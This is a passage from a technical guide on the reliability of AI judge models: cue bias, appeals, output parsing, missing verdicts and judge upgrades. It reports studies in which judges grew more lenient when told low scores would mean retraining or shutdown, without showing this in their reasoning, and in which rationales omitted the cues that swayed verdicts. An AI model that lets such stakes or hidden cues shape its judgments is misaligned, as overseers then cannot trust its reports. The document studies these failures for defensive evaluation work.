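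The loan decisions contain an example of the second kind. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version of an application and as less important than the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The ratio was real both times, but it cannot explain why the decisions differed. Marioriyad and colleagues did not sort the judges' rationales this way, so their results measure how often judges omitted the label but not how often they invented a reason.

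An operator faces the same problem in either case. Silence about a cue is not evidence that the cue had no effect.

### Judges who know what their verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content* (April 2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested a different kind of cue. Three judges labelled 1,520 chatbot replies safe or unsafe, first with a neutral system prompt and then with one of three added statements: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

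The largest effect was on subtly harmful replies. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected this mention to make judges stricter.

The overall pattern is weaker than this example. The paper counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that includes comparisons with no change. In its detailed tables, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and message, but averaging the detailed tables gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6 with no repeat of the neutral prompt, so some of its changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

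Gupta and colleagues then searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for signs that it had taken the consequences into account. They found none in 4,560 traces and concluded that inspecting the reasoning cannot reveal the bias. But the search terms included everyday words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently", some of which should appear by chance in thousands of traces about dangerous chemicals and other harmful topics. A count of zero suggests a fault in the search or in the stored traces. Some output does seem to be missing, since the tables show only 9 to 13 DeepSeek-R1 verdicts in some conditions that should have had 80.

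The experiment gives some support to the claim that judges become more lenient when told the stakes, but little to the claim that this leniency doesn't show in their reasoning. Withholding the stakes is an easy precaution either way, since grading a model rarely requires information about what will happen to it.

### Tests on judges from 2026

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine kinds of cue test on newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They sent each original prompt twice, which let them subtract the changes that repetition alone causes:

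excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

If 12% of verdicts change with a fake citation and 4% change when the judge sees the same prompt again, the excess is 8 percentage points. A judge counted as biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this excess was above 5 points.

Swapping the order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 language models. The study also covered eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They were about 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models and more consistent, but all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Each was biased in three to eight of 12 tests. Several also favoured an answer that was said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model.

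Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. That drop may overstate the bias, because both answers reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and an angry or fearful rewrite could make the better answer less clear or coherent.

Typed decision models give no rationale, so an auditor can find their biases only through tests of this kind. Their probabilities help the auditor, since most cues mainly flipped verdicts the model was already unsure of. The study did not measure whether the language models' explanations mentioned the cues.

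Zhao, Wang and Chen (September 2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, examined rationales from recent judges. They compared pairs of answers with the same content, one of which displayed source labels or blocks of evidence. The judge could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

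When the answer with citations won, nearly all the rationales mentioned sources or citations, often calling the answer better supported or easier to verify. Citations are easier to present as a merit than an author's age or a date, which may be why the rationales mention them. An auditor could spot this bias by reading the rationales, but the verdicts would still be wrong.

### Hiding the cue or fixing the evidence first

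*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested a remedy on five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared two summaries of a document, each labeled as the work of a language model or an older summarization method. In most tests, both summaries were in fact paraphrases by the same language model.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
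| True | The labels assigned as correct |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Revealed after | Flipped labels first, then the correct ones after the verdict |

Their remedy separates the evidence from the verdict:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, but gives no verdict.
2. The notes become final, and the judge can no longer edit them.
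3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The scores determine the verdict, and the rationale must refer to the notes.

When the labels changed after the first verdict, judges with an ordinary prompt revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while judges with fixed notes revised 5% to 22%. Fixed notes also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Padding shifted verdicts toward the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary prompt, but by at most 2 points with fixed notes. When the prompt just told the judge to consider the four criteria, the shift grew to 9 to 14 points.

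The case for the remedy is weaker because the judge was never asked to reconsider with unchanged labels. Some revisions may therefore be a reaction to the second request itself.

The results for true and flipped labels are also hard to reconcile. With true labels and the ordinary prompt, every shift in the verdicts went toward the summary that the label favoured, but with flipped labels almost none did. If the judges simply preferred one label, swapping the labels should have reversed the effect.

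Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance above 0.5 means that the explanations' embeddings point in broadly opposite directions. That is implausible for two explanations of the same choice, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

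The judges with fixed notes also declared far more ties, on 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons. A tie is correct for two paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always declares one would resist cues and be of little use. Zhao and colleagues tested for this problem on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Two annotators agreed that the answer without citations was better in 91 of the pairs. Some instructions to ignore citations led the judges to call such pairs ties.

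Removing the citations worked better than telling the judge to ignore them. In a first call, a model rewrote both answers without citations but kept the reasoning and noted any gaps. In a second call, the judge compared the rewritten versions and chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. This method doubles the number of calls and requires the operator to know in advance which cue to remove.

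### Counterarguments and appeals

When a person appeals a decision, the judge reads an argument against its own verdict. Unlike a date label, that argument may be relevant, so a changed verdict is not automatically a mistake. *Jagged Judges* (August 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often such changes improve the verdict. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as labelling content as safe or toxic.

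Judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts, depending on the model, when the question was repeated or the prompt was trivially changed. They changed 25% to 71% under ten turns of scripted pressure. The scripts expressed doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to an expert or claimed that three other reviewers disagreed. When another model wrote the objections and adapted them to the judge's replies, 62% to 91% of verdicts changed. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts in the first test (2%) but changed 44% under sustained pressure. A judge's consistency across repeated runs therefore does not predict how it will respond when its verdict is challenged.

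Where a reference label existed, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% of the changes with the adaptive persuader. If 100 people appeal and the judge reverses 40 decisions, 60% of them wrongly, then 24 correct decisions become wrong and 16 wrong ones become correct, a net loss of eight correct decisions.

The figures show that the judges were poor at telling good objections from bad ones, but not that pressure particularly undermines correct verdicts. If a judge is right on 60% of yes-or-no items and reverses itself at random, 60% of the reversals will be mistakes. The study also selected difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive persuader was just as effective.

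Judges respond to an argument's content as well as its presence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026) tested 14 judges on incorrect answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation cut the average rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had themselves called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more of the incorrect answers.

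A false claim may sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), a judge with access to the system confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly. After reading a false note from a supposed expert, it still failed the agent's work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

In such cases, the rationale may be faithful. A judge that gives in to a bad argument can cite that argument openly, and the new verdict will still be wrong. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among the nine models before any pressure was a better warning sign. It predicted changes in verdicts more accurately than repeated runs of one judge did, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.42. An operator could use this disagreement to decide which appeals a person should review.

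## Output formats and errors in reading the verdict

Cues and objections change the verdict a judge writes. Software then reads the judge's text to set the program variable that an action rule uses. This step, *extraction*, can go wrong even when the judge has written a correct verdict and a sound rationale.

### From the prompt to the stored value

In the chest-pain case, the judge is prompted to return a JSON object and generates text until it finishes or reaches the operator's length limit. Code called a *parser* then searches the text for the `criteria_met` field, which holds the verdict. If the parser doesn't find the field, the program may store a default value that a programmer chose. Each of these steps has its own typical failures.

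| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It asks for a format that the judge often breaks | One judge's outputs often fail to parse, while another's rarely do |
| Generation | The judge refuses, repeats itself or adds markup around the verdict | Empty outputs, very long outputs, or many failures of the same kind |
| Length limit | Generation stops before the verdict | Outputs that end mid-sentence, all at the same length |
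| Parser | The code misses the verdict or matches the wrong word | A label that never occurs, or an implausibly high score |
| Default value | The program stores a pass or a fail when it has found no verdict | No missing verdicts at all, even for empty outputs |

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested whether 37 judge models could give their verdicts in a requested format, using four formats and 15 items. Nearly all models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could put a verdict in double brackets or include a JSON object somewhere in their output. Few consistently returned only a JSON object, and requests to put the verdict at the end gave mixed results.

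Whether a JSON object with a friendly sentence in front of it counts as valid depends on how strict the parser is. Biskupski and Kleber used a tolerant parser and kept only the 30 judges that produced valid JSON in at least 90% of their outputs. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, so the researchers made the parser more tolerant to avoid losing such a prominent model. The parser's tolerance therefore partly determined which judges stayed in the study.

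### Verdicts lost to the length limit

A length limit causes the most trouble when the verdict comes last. Ayyagari ran into this problem in a pilot where Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 80 pairs of answers ten times in each order. The judge had 4,096 tokens to explain its choice in ordinary text and then name A, B or a tie. About 24% of its outputs, roughly 380 of 1,600, had no readable verdict. On the same task, almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs had one.

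Explanations for this prompt normally take a few hundred tokens, so thorough explanations don't account for the lost verdicts. Ayyagari attributes them to repetition loops, in which a model at temperature 0 repeats the same passage until it reaches the limit. The pilot also restricted the judge to 128 thinking tokens, the minimum the model accepts, and Ayyagari expects that a normal setting would have prevented most of the loops. The 24% failure rate therefore illustrates the risk of length limits but is not typical for this judge.

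For the main test, Ayyagari switched to *schema-constrained output*. At every step, the software that runs the model blocks any token that would break a fixed format, in this case a JSON object with an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The failures fell to about zero, and the judge could still reason before it chose.

The reason this worked is less clear. The explanation field accepts any text, so a loop inside it could still run to the limit and leave no verdict. The required format seems to have kept the judge from starting to loop.

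Asking for the verdict first does not guarantee that a model will return one. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether C or C++ functions had a security flaw. These models review code, not other models' answers, but they also return a verdict and a rationale. The prompt asked for the verdict on the first line, but with a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 produced no verdict in 19.3% of its outputs, presumably because its reasoning used up the limit before the answer began.

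| Model | No verdict at 1,024 tokens | No verdict at 4,096 tokens | No verdict at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 11.0% | 0.6% |

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached even the highest limit in 10% of its outputs. A limit that is high enough for one judge can therefore be too low for another, so an operator who changes judges should check the limit again.

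### Parsers that match the wrong word

A missing verdict is at least noticeable if the program reports it. A parser that finds the wrong verdict gives no such sign. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parser worked roughly like this:

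```python
if "CORRECT" in judge_output:
    verdict = "CORRECT"
elif "INCORRECT" in judge_output:
    verdict = "INCORRECT"
```

The parser searched for the word CORRECT before INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, it read both labels as CORRECT. The first set of results had 190 correct answers, none incorrect, 10 retracted and none unclear, and gave Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, an initial accuracy of 100% on trivia questions. When the researchers screened a pool of 300 such questions, the model answered 46.6% correctly.

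Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because they had read some of the transcripts and knew they contained wrong answers. They changed the parser to match whole words and to look for INCORRECT first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they could redo the grading in minutes without repeating the conversations, which had taken hours. An operator who also saves the judge's raw output can run a corrected parser on it without calling the judge again.

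Matching whole words does not solve every case, because a parser looking for "vulnerable" will still find it in "not vulnerable". It is safer to choose labels that do not contain each other, or to read a true/false field from a JSON object.

The same study shows why a text search is a poor substitute for a judge. A common way to grade trivia answers is to check whether the text contains the correct answer. If the correct answer is Mars but the model, after a user pushes back, says the planet is not Mars but Venus, the search still finds "Mars" and marks the reply as correct. For the two models tested, this method's estimates of how often they gave up correct answers were about 18 and 24 percentage points lower than the judge's.

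Parsers can also be too strict. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, Ministral 3 8B put its verdict in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text kept the parser from recognizing 14.1% of its verdicts. A parser that ignored the asterisks missed only 0.5%, and the model's score rose from 0.083 to 0.114. In 27% of cases, VulnLLM-R 7B, a model trained for security work, wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable", the format from its training, instead of the line specified in the prompt.

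### Reading the whole text instead

An operator can avoid such parsing problems by giving the full output to another model and asking what verdict it contains. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared this method with their parser. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B, read each analysis and reported whether its verdict was that the function was vulnerable.

The functions came in pairs, one version with a known flaw and one with that flaw repaired. A model earned credit for a pair only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. For most models, the choice of method hardly mattered. Where an output had a verdict line, the readers typically agreed with it 97% to almost 100% of the time, and the median change in score was 0.001.

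The exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to stop refusing requests. Its verdict line was "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, which gave it a score of 0.006. The readers agreed with those lines on only 63% to 66% of outputs. When their readings replaced the verdict lines, the score rose to between 0.16 and 0.18.

Chance could account for that rise, so it doesn't show that the rationales were better than the verdicts. A model that flags 65% of functions at random would flag the flawed function and clear the repaired one in 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 23% of pairs, which is higher than the score from the full text. The result shows only that this model's rationales often contradict its verdicts.

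The readers also disagreed with one another. With gpt-oss-120b as the reader, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.111 to 0.064, and the scores of the Qwen3.6 models fell by 0.06 to 0.11. With the other two readers, the Qwen3.6 scores fell by at most 0.03. In nearly all its disagreements, gpt-oss-120b read "vulnerable" where the verdict line was "not vulnerable", and about two thirds of these cases involved repaired functions. An analysis of a repaired function may describe the danger that a new check prevents, which could mislead a reader.

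Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend requiring a verdict line, extracting it with a fixed parser, and reporting how often a reader disagrees with it. The line and parser keep the score reproducible, and the disagreement rate reveals a model like the modified gpt-oss-20b. Comparing the reader's judgment with the stored verdict would also catch the CORRECT/INCORRECT error if the judge wrote rationales, because rationales that describe mistakes would appear beside a stored value of CORRECT.

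### What a fixed format costs in judging

A fixed format prevents many extraction errors, but it could also make the verdicts worse. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that assess plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. The judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a one-sentence justification, to each of the choice of tools, their settings, their order and whether they cover the whole request. The study measures how closely these scores match those of a rule-based program that has access to the correct plan.

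When Qwen3 32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B and had the correct plan as a reference, a JSON format with a separate entry for each aspect beat a free-form answer by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The advantage was smaller when QwQ 32B judged plans by SmolLM3 3B, at 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones. On hard requests, the free-form answer was 0.8 points better.

The gains may come from the rubrics rather than from JSON, since the structured prompt also told judges what to check for each aspect. A fairer test would give the same rubrics to a judge that answers in free text. The results show that a structured prompt need not worsen a judge's performance, although they cover only two combinations of judge and model.

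Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether an emotional story in an application would sway eight models on decisions that follow explicit rules, such as refusing a loan to an applicant with a credit score below 680. They suspected that answering in JSON might have protected the models by leaving no room for sympathetic reasoning, so they repeated the test with free-text answers.

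The story shifted the approval rate by −0.8 points with free text and −0.5 with JSON. The reported difference was −0.2 points, so JSON gave no visible protection. However, each shift had an uncertainty of about 3.5 points in either direction, so the test could have missed a small effect. It also measured only the story's influence, not whether one format led to more correct decisions.

Software recovered a decision from every free-text answer but from only 96% of the JSON answers. It may have misread some of the free-text answers, however, because for 19.5% of them it relied on the first match it found, and an answer can mention approval before it refuses. With a simpler schema that asked only for a decision and the rules the model had applied, 2.1% of outputs failed to follow the instructions, compared with 5.6% when the schema also asked for the facts the model had used and ignored.

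### What a fixed format costs in problem solving

The evidence for large losses comes from models that solve problems themselves. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models questions in mathematics, science and logic and asked for answers in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average when they had to use a format rather than free text. When no tokens were blocked, the losses ranged from 0.9 points for Olmo 3.1 32B to 6.6 points for Qwen3 8B.

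Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher with an output format. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, scored 5.2 points lower.

Most of the drop in scores came from asking for a format rather than from enforcing it with schema-constrained output. Lee and colleagues tested the same prompt with and without blocking invalid tokens, for each combination of open model, subject and format. Of the 39 combinations with a clear effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. Blocking can still lower scores sharply in particular cases. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, but lost nothing when it enforced JSON.

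Extraction errors can make a format seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. On the mathematics questions, the researchers' parser kept missing correct answers that had unfamiliar markup around them. When they switched to a judge model for scoring, the measured loss of accuracy shrank. Researchers comparing formats have to rule out extraction errors before they attribute wrong answers to the format.

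Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss with GPT-4o mini on 100 hard mathematics problems.

| Required output | Correct answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with many required fields | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A function call is an output that contains only the values a program needs, such as a final answer. When the model had to make a function call, it wrote no reasoning beforehand, so it had to fit all its work into those values. When the call was optional, the model made it on only eight of the 100 problems and solved 57% of the full set. The nine-point drop with plain JSON could be due to chance because the set is so small.

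Fan argues that an output format hurts performance when a problem is close to the limit of what the model can do. On easy school mathematics, JSON changed the scores of four models by at most four points. On hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with JSON and free text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with free text to 52.5% with JSON.

Much of Haiku's loss came from the length limit. If Fan's software found no answer field, it took the last number in the text, so an output cut off partway could count as a wrong answer instead of a missing one. But the limit does not explain every loss, because GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when the limit was four times as high and none of its outputs reached it.

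Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned in free text before writing the JSON. Haiku's accuracy was 82% with this order, 54% when it had to reason inside the JSON, and 89% with no JSON. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call.

These results apply to a judge only to the extent that its task involves solving a problem, such as checking a proof. Requiring a function call is not harmful in itself. Ayyagari made the Claude judges return their verdicts through a function call, but it included a field for an explanation. For difficult items, a schema should therefore have room for reasoning before the verdict, unless the judge already produces a reasoning trace.

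### Missing verdicts

Even a good format leaves some outputs without a verdict. The program then has to record what happened, and a field that allows only `true` and `false` forces it to invent a judgment. A third value, such as `null`, avoids this. It helps to store the reason and the raw text as well:

```json
{
  "criteria_met": null,
  "missing_reason": "length_limit",
  "raw_output": "The reply advises an ambulance but"
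}
```

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies and 24% of its verdicts are missing, as in Ayyagari's pilot. The other 760 verdicts are 608 passes and 152 fails. The reported pass rate depends on what the program does with the 240 missing verdicts.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Calculation | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a pass | (608 + 240) / 1,000 | 84.8% |
| Count as a fail | 608 / 1,000 | 60.8% |
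| Drop | 608 / 760 | 80.0% |
| Keep as a separate state | 608 passes, 152 fails, 240 missing | Between 60.8% and 84.8% |

The range in the last row is 24 points wide, the same as the share of missing verdicts. Only more information about the missing cases can narrow the range.

Dropping the missing verdicts assumes that the replies without one are as good as the rest. Suppose verdicts tend to go missing on long, confused replies, and only 120 of the 240 replies without a verdict deserve a pass. The true pass rate is then (608 + 120) / 1,000, or 72.8%, and dropping the missing verdicts overstates it by 7.2 points. A second chatbot with the same true rate but no missing verdicts would appear to be 7.2 points worse.

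The consequences are more direct when each verdict triggers an action. In this example, counting missing verdicts as passes lets through 120 replies that should have failed, and counting them as fails rejects 120 that should have passed. The program can't really drop missing verdicts, because it must do something with each reply. If it rejects a reply only when the verdict is `false`, a missing verdict has the same effect as a pass.

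Even a default of `false` is not always strict. On a HealthBench criterion with negative points, it spares the reply a deduction. In the earlier scoring example, storing `false` for a missing verdict on the error would raise the reply's score from 0.07 to 0.64.

A default can also be part of the judge's instructions. When the judges in *AgentJudgeBench* had no correct plan to compare with, their prompt set the starting score at 1.0. Verma and colleagues lowered it to 0.5 and measured the effect on hard requests. Agreement with the rule-based program rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans by the two weakest models, which had the most mistakes to find, but by at most one point on plans by the other three.

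Missing verdicts are rarely a random sample. Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude three OpenAI models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked items that seemed harmful or illegal. A safety test that dropped only the blocked items would lose many of the cases it was meant to cover.

The number of lost verdicts can also differ between the two sides of an experiment. In Chun and Elkins's main test, Mistral 7B returned no valid decision for 71 of 1,080 applications with an emotional story and 134 of 1,080 with a neutral text. Among the valid decisions, the story lowered the approval rate by 2.6 points. If each missing decision could have been either an approval or a denial, the possible effects span 19 points ((71 + 134) / 1,080) and include zero. Chun and Elkins use a narrower range, based only on the 63 additional losses on the neutral side, but they also treat the result as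 only suggestive.

Running the judge again recovers some missing verdicts, but the 24% lost in Ayyagari's pilot were concentrated in certain items. One item had no readable verdict in any of its ten runs, which would happen less than once in a million items if each run had an independent 24% chance of failure. Most items kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so the others must have lost more than a third of theirs on average. One identical retry would therefore leave more verdicts missing than the roughly 6% expected if losses were independent. A retry with a higher length limit or a different format is more promising.

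Ayyagari calculated flip rates from the remaining verdicts and excluded the item that had none. In the main test, the program stopped if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run were unreadable. At least 99.8% were valid, so the treatment of missing verdicts can change a pass rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Asking another model to supply the missing verdict is riskier. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, about 5,200 outputs had no verdict line, yet the three reader models gave a verdict on more than 99% of them. Another reader model, Grok 4.3, received 86 empty outputs and answered "not vulnerable" every time. The instructions allowed only `true` or `false`, so the models had no proper way to report that an analysis reached no conclusion. A reader model needs a third option for these cases as much as the program does.

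## Replacing the judge model

Upgrading the judge can change a pipeline's decisions even when software reads every verdict correctly. Operators can't always avoid upgrades. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that providers may retire old versions or update models without notice.

Upgrading a judge model usually changes only its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. The prompt, the parser and the threshold stay the same, even though the operator chose the threshold to suit the old judge. A cut-off of 7 is no longer suitable if the new judge scores acceptable work below 7.

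### Three ways scores can change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three failures, each with its own repair. Suppose a pipeline accepts research proposals that score 7 or more, and the old judge scored proposals A, B and C at 6, 7 and 8.

| Scores | A | B | C | Accepted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6 | 7 | 8 | B and C | None needed |
| New judge, origin moved | 7 | 8 | 9 | All three | Calibrate |
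| New judge, order changed | 8 | 6 | 7 | A and C | Rescore |
| New judge, resolution lost | 7 | 7 | 7 | All three | Withhold |

If the origin has moved, the operator can *calibrate* by raising the cut-off to 8. If the order has changed, no cut-off accepts B and C without A. A single judge has to rank all the proposals, so the operator must either rescore them with the new judge or keep the old one. If the scores have lost resolution, rescoring only produces more 7s, and the operator should withhold the new judge until a different prompt or model restores the resolution.

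The average score is 7 both for the old judge and in the last two rows, so a dashboard that tracks only the average wouldn't show the two failures that calibration can't fix.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with the formula

s = g(w · z + b)

where z holds the judge's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w holds the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g turns the total into a score. A change in b moves the origin. A change in the relative weights can reverse pairs. Suppose one proposal rates 3 for soundness and 1 for novelty, and another rates 1 and 3. If soundness counts double, their totals are 7 and 5, but if novelty counts double, they are 5 and 7. If g becomes flat, different totals produce the same score. The formula helps to classify the failures, but the experiments measured only scores and could not identify the weights inside a judge.

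### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They compared adjacent versions of three open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 (both 27B), Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 (both 24B). Using open weights let them fix the exact version of each judge. The judges scored proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws.

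Of the 348 proposals, 48 formed an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items that an operator rescores whenever the judge changes. It had 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed the pool, which represented a pipeline's normal work. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, main measures and analysis code for each stage before they collected that stage's scores.

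| Measure | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average change, pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement, two runs of one version (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |

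The first three rows are in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Two of the three upgrades made the judge more lenient on average. Three upgrades are too few to show that leniency is typical, and in a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

The new version of Qwen differed from the old one mainly in being more lenient, by 0.23 to 0.41 standard deviations, with weak, middling and strong proposals alike. A linear conversion that Zhang and Yang fitted to 80 pool proposals typically removed about 81% of the average gap between the versions on the rest of the pool. But even a conversion fitted to the full pool reduced the spread of the gaps on individual proposals by less than 8%. Much of that spread is noise between runs, which no conversion could remove.

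Gemma's average score changed little, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. A wider spread of scores would produce the same pattern without changing the ranking. The two versions also agreed with each other much less (0.51) than either agreed with itself (0.70 and 0.82), which is better evidence that the ranking changed.

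A new judge can change the ranking for the better. In the study, Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other judges. Rescoring makes the ranking consistent, but finding out which judge ranks better requires reference labels.

Newer releases are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on sets of answers with human labels. None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases showed a statistically significant difference, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points.

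### An upgrade that gave nearly every proposal the same score

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. A pipeline that selects the top 30% of 300 proposals has to pick 90, but only about 20 had a different score. Even if all 20 had scored higher than the rest, a tie-breaking rule would have had to choose the other 70.

After the upgrade, 59% of the top 30% changed. Two random selections of that size would differ by 70% on average, so the new selection had little to do with the old one. The upgrade doesn't account for all of the change, because two runs of the old version differed by 38%. The 59% figure is also fragile, since a later comparison in the same paper puts the change at about 34%. How ties are broken could explain much of the difference between the two figures. The concentration of scores is firmer evidence of the failure.

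The output otherwise looked normal. All 252 outputs that Zhang and Yang checked parsed correctly, were of ordinary length (about 460 characters), and contained no repetition loops. The rationales were specific to each proposal, and on average two of them shared only about 5% of their three-word sequences. An operator who monitored parsing errors and read a few rationales would have seen no sign of a problem.

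A separate prompt asked both versions of the judge to list a proposal's defects without scoring it. On average, the new version listed more defects for flawed anchors (8.75) than for clean ones (8.0), while the old version listed fewer for flawed anchors (11.7) than for clean ones (12.5). Zhang and Yang conclude that the new judge could still tell good work from bad and failed only when it turned its assessment into a score.

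The defect counts weakly support that conclusion. They imply a roughly 65% probability that the new judge lists more defects for a flawed proposal than for a clean one, compared with 50% for guessing. With 12 proposals in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning repaired part of the failure. These are results on the 48 anchors:

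| Version and prompt | Share with the most common score | Standard deviation of scores | Gap between clean and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, original | 42% | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 3.1, reworded | 60% | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| 3.2, original | 90% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3.2, reworded | 65% | 0.53 | 0.92 |

With the new wording, version 3.2 still used a narrower range of scores than the old version, but it separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than the old version had with the original prompt. Changing the temperature made little difference. The failure therefore came from combining these weights with this prompt, and an operator who changes the model should treat the prompt as untested.

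The loss of resolution was also limited to proposals. When the same two versions reviewed 48 short Python programs, half of them with a bug, no single score made up more than 31% of the new version's results. The score gap between clean and buggy programs hardly changed (1.66 to 1.50). But the average score rose from 5.04 to 6.83, so a cut-off of 6 would have failed the average program before the upgrade and passed it afterwards.

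The Mistral case is a strong reason to check how a new judge's scores are distributed before acting on them, but a weaker reason to act on rationales instead. Zhang and Yang did not test whether the rationales that came with the identical scores could separate good proposals from bad ones, and the defect lists came from a different prompt. A chart of the first hundred scores would have shown the problem without anyone reading a rationale.

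### Giving both versions the same facts

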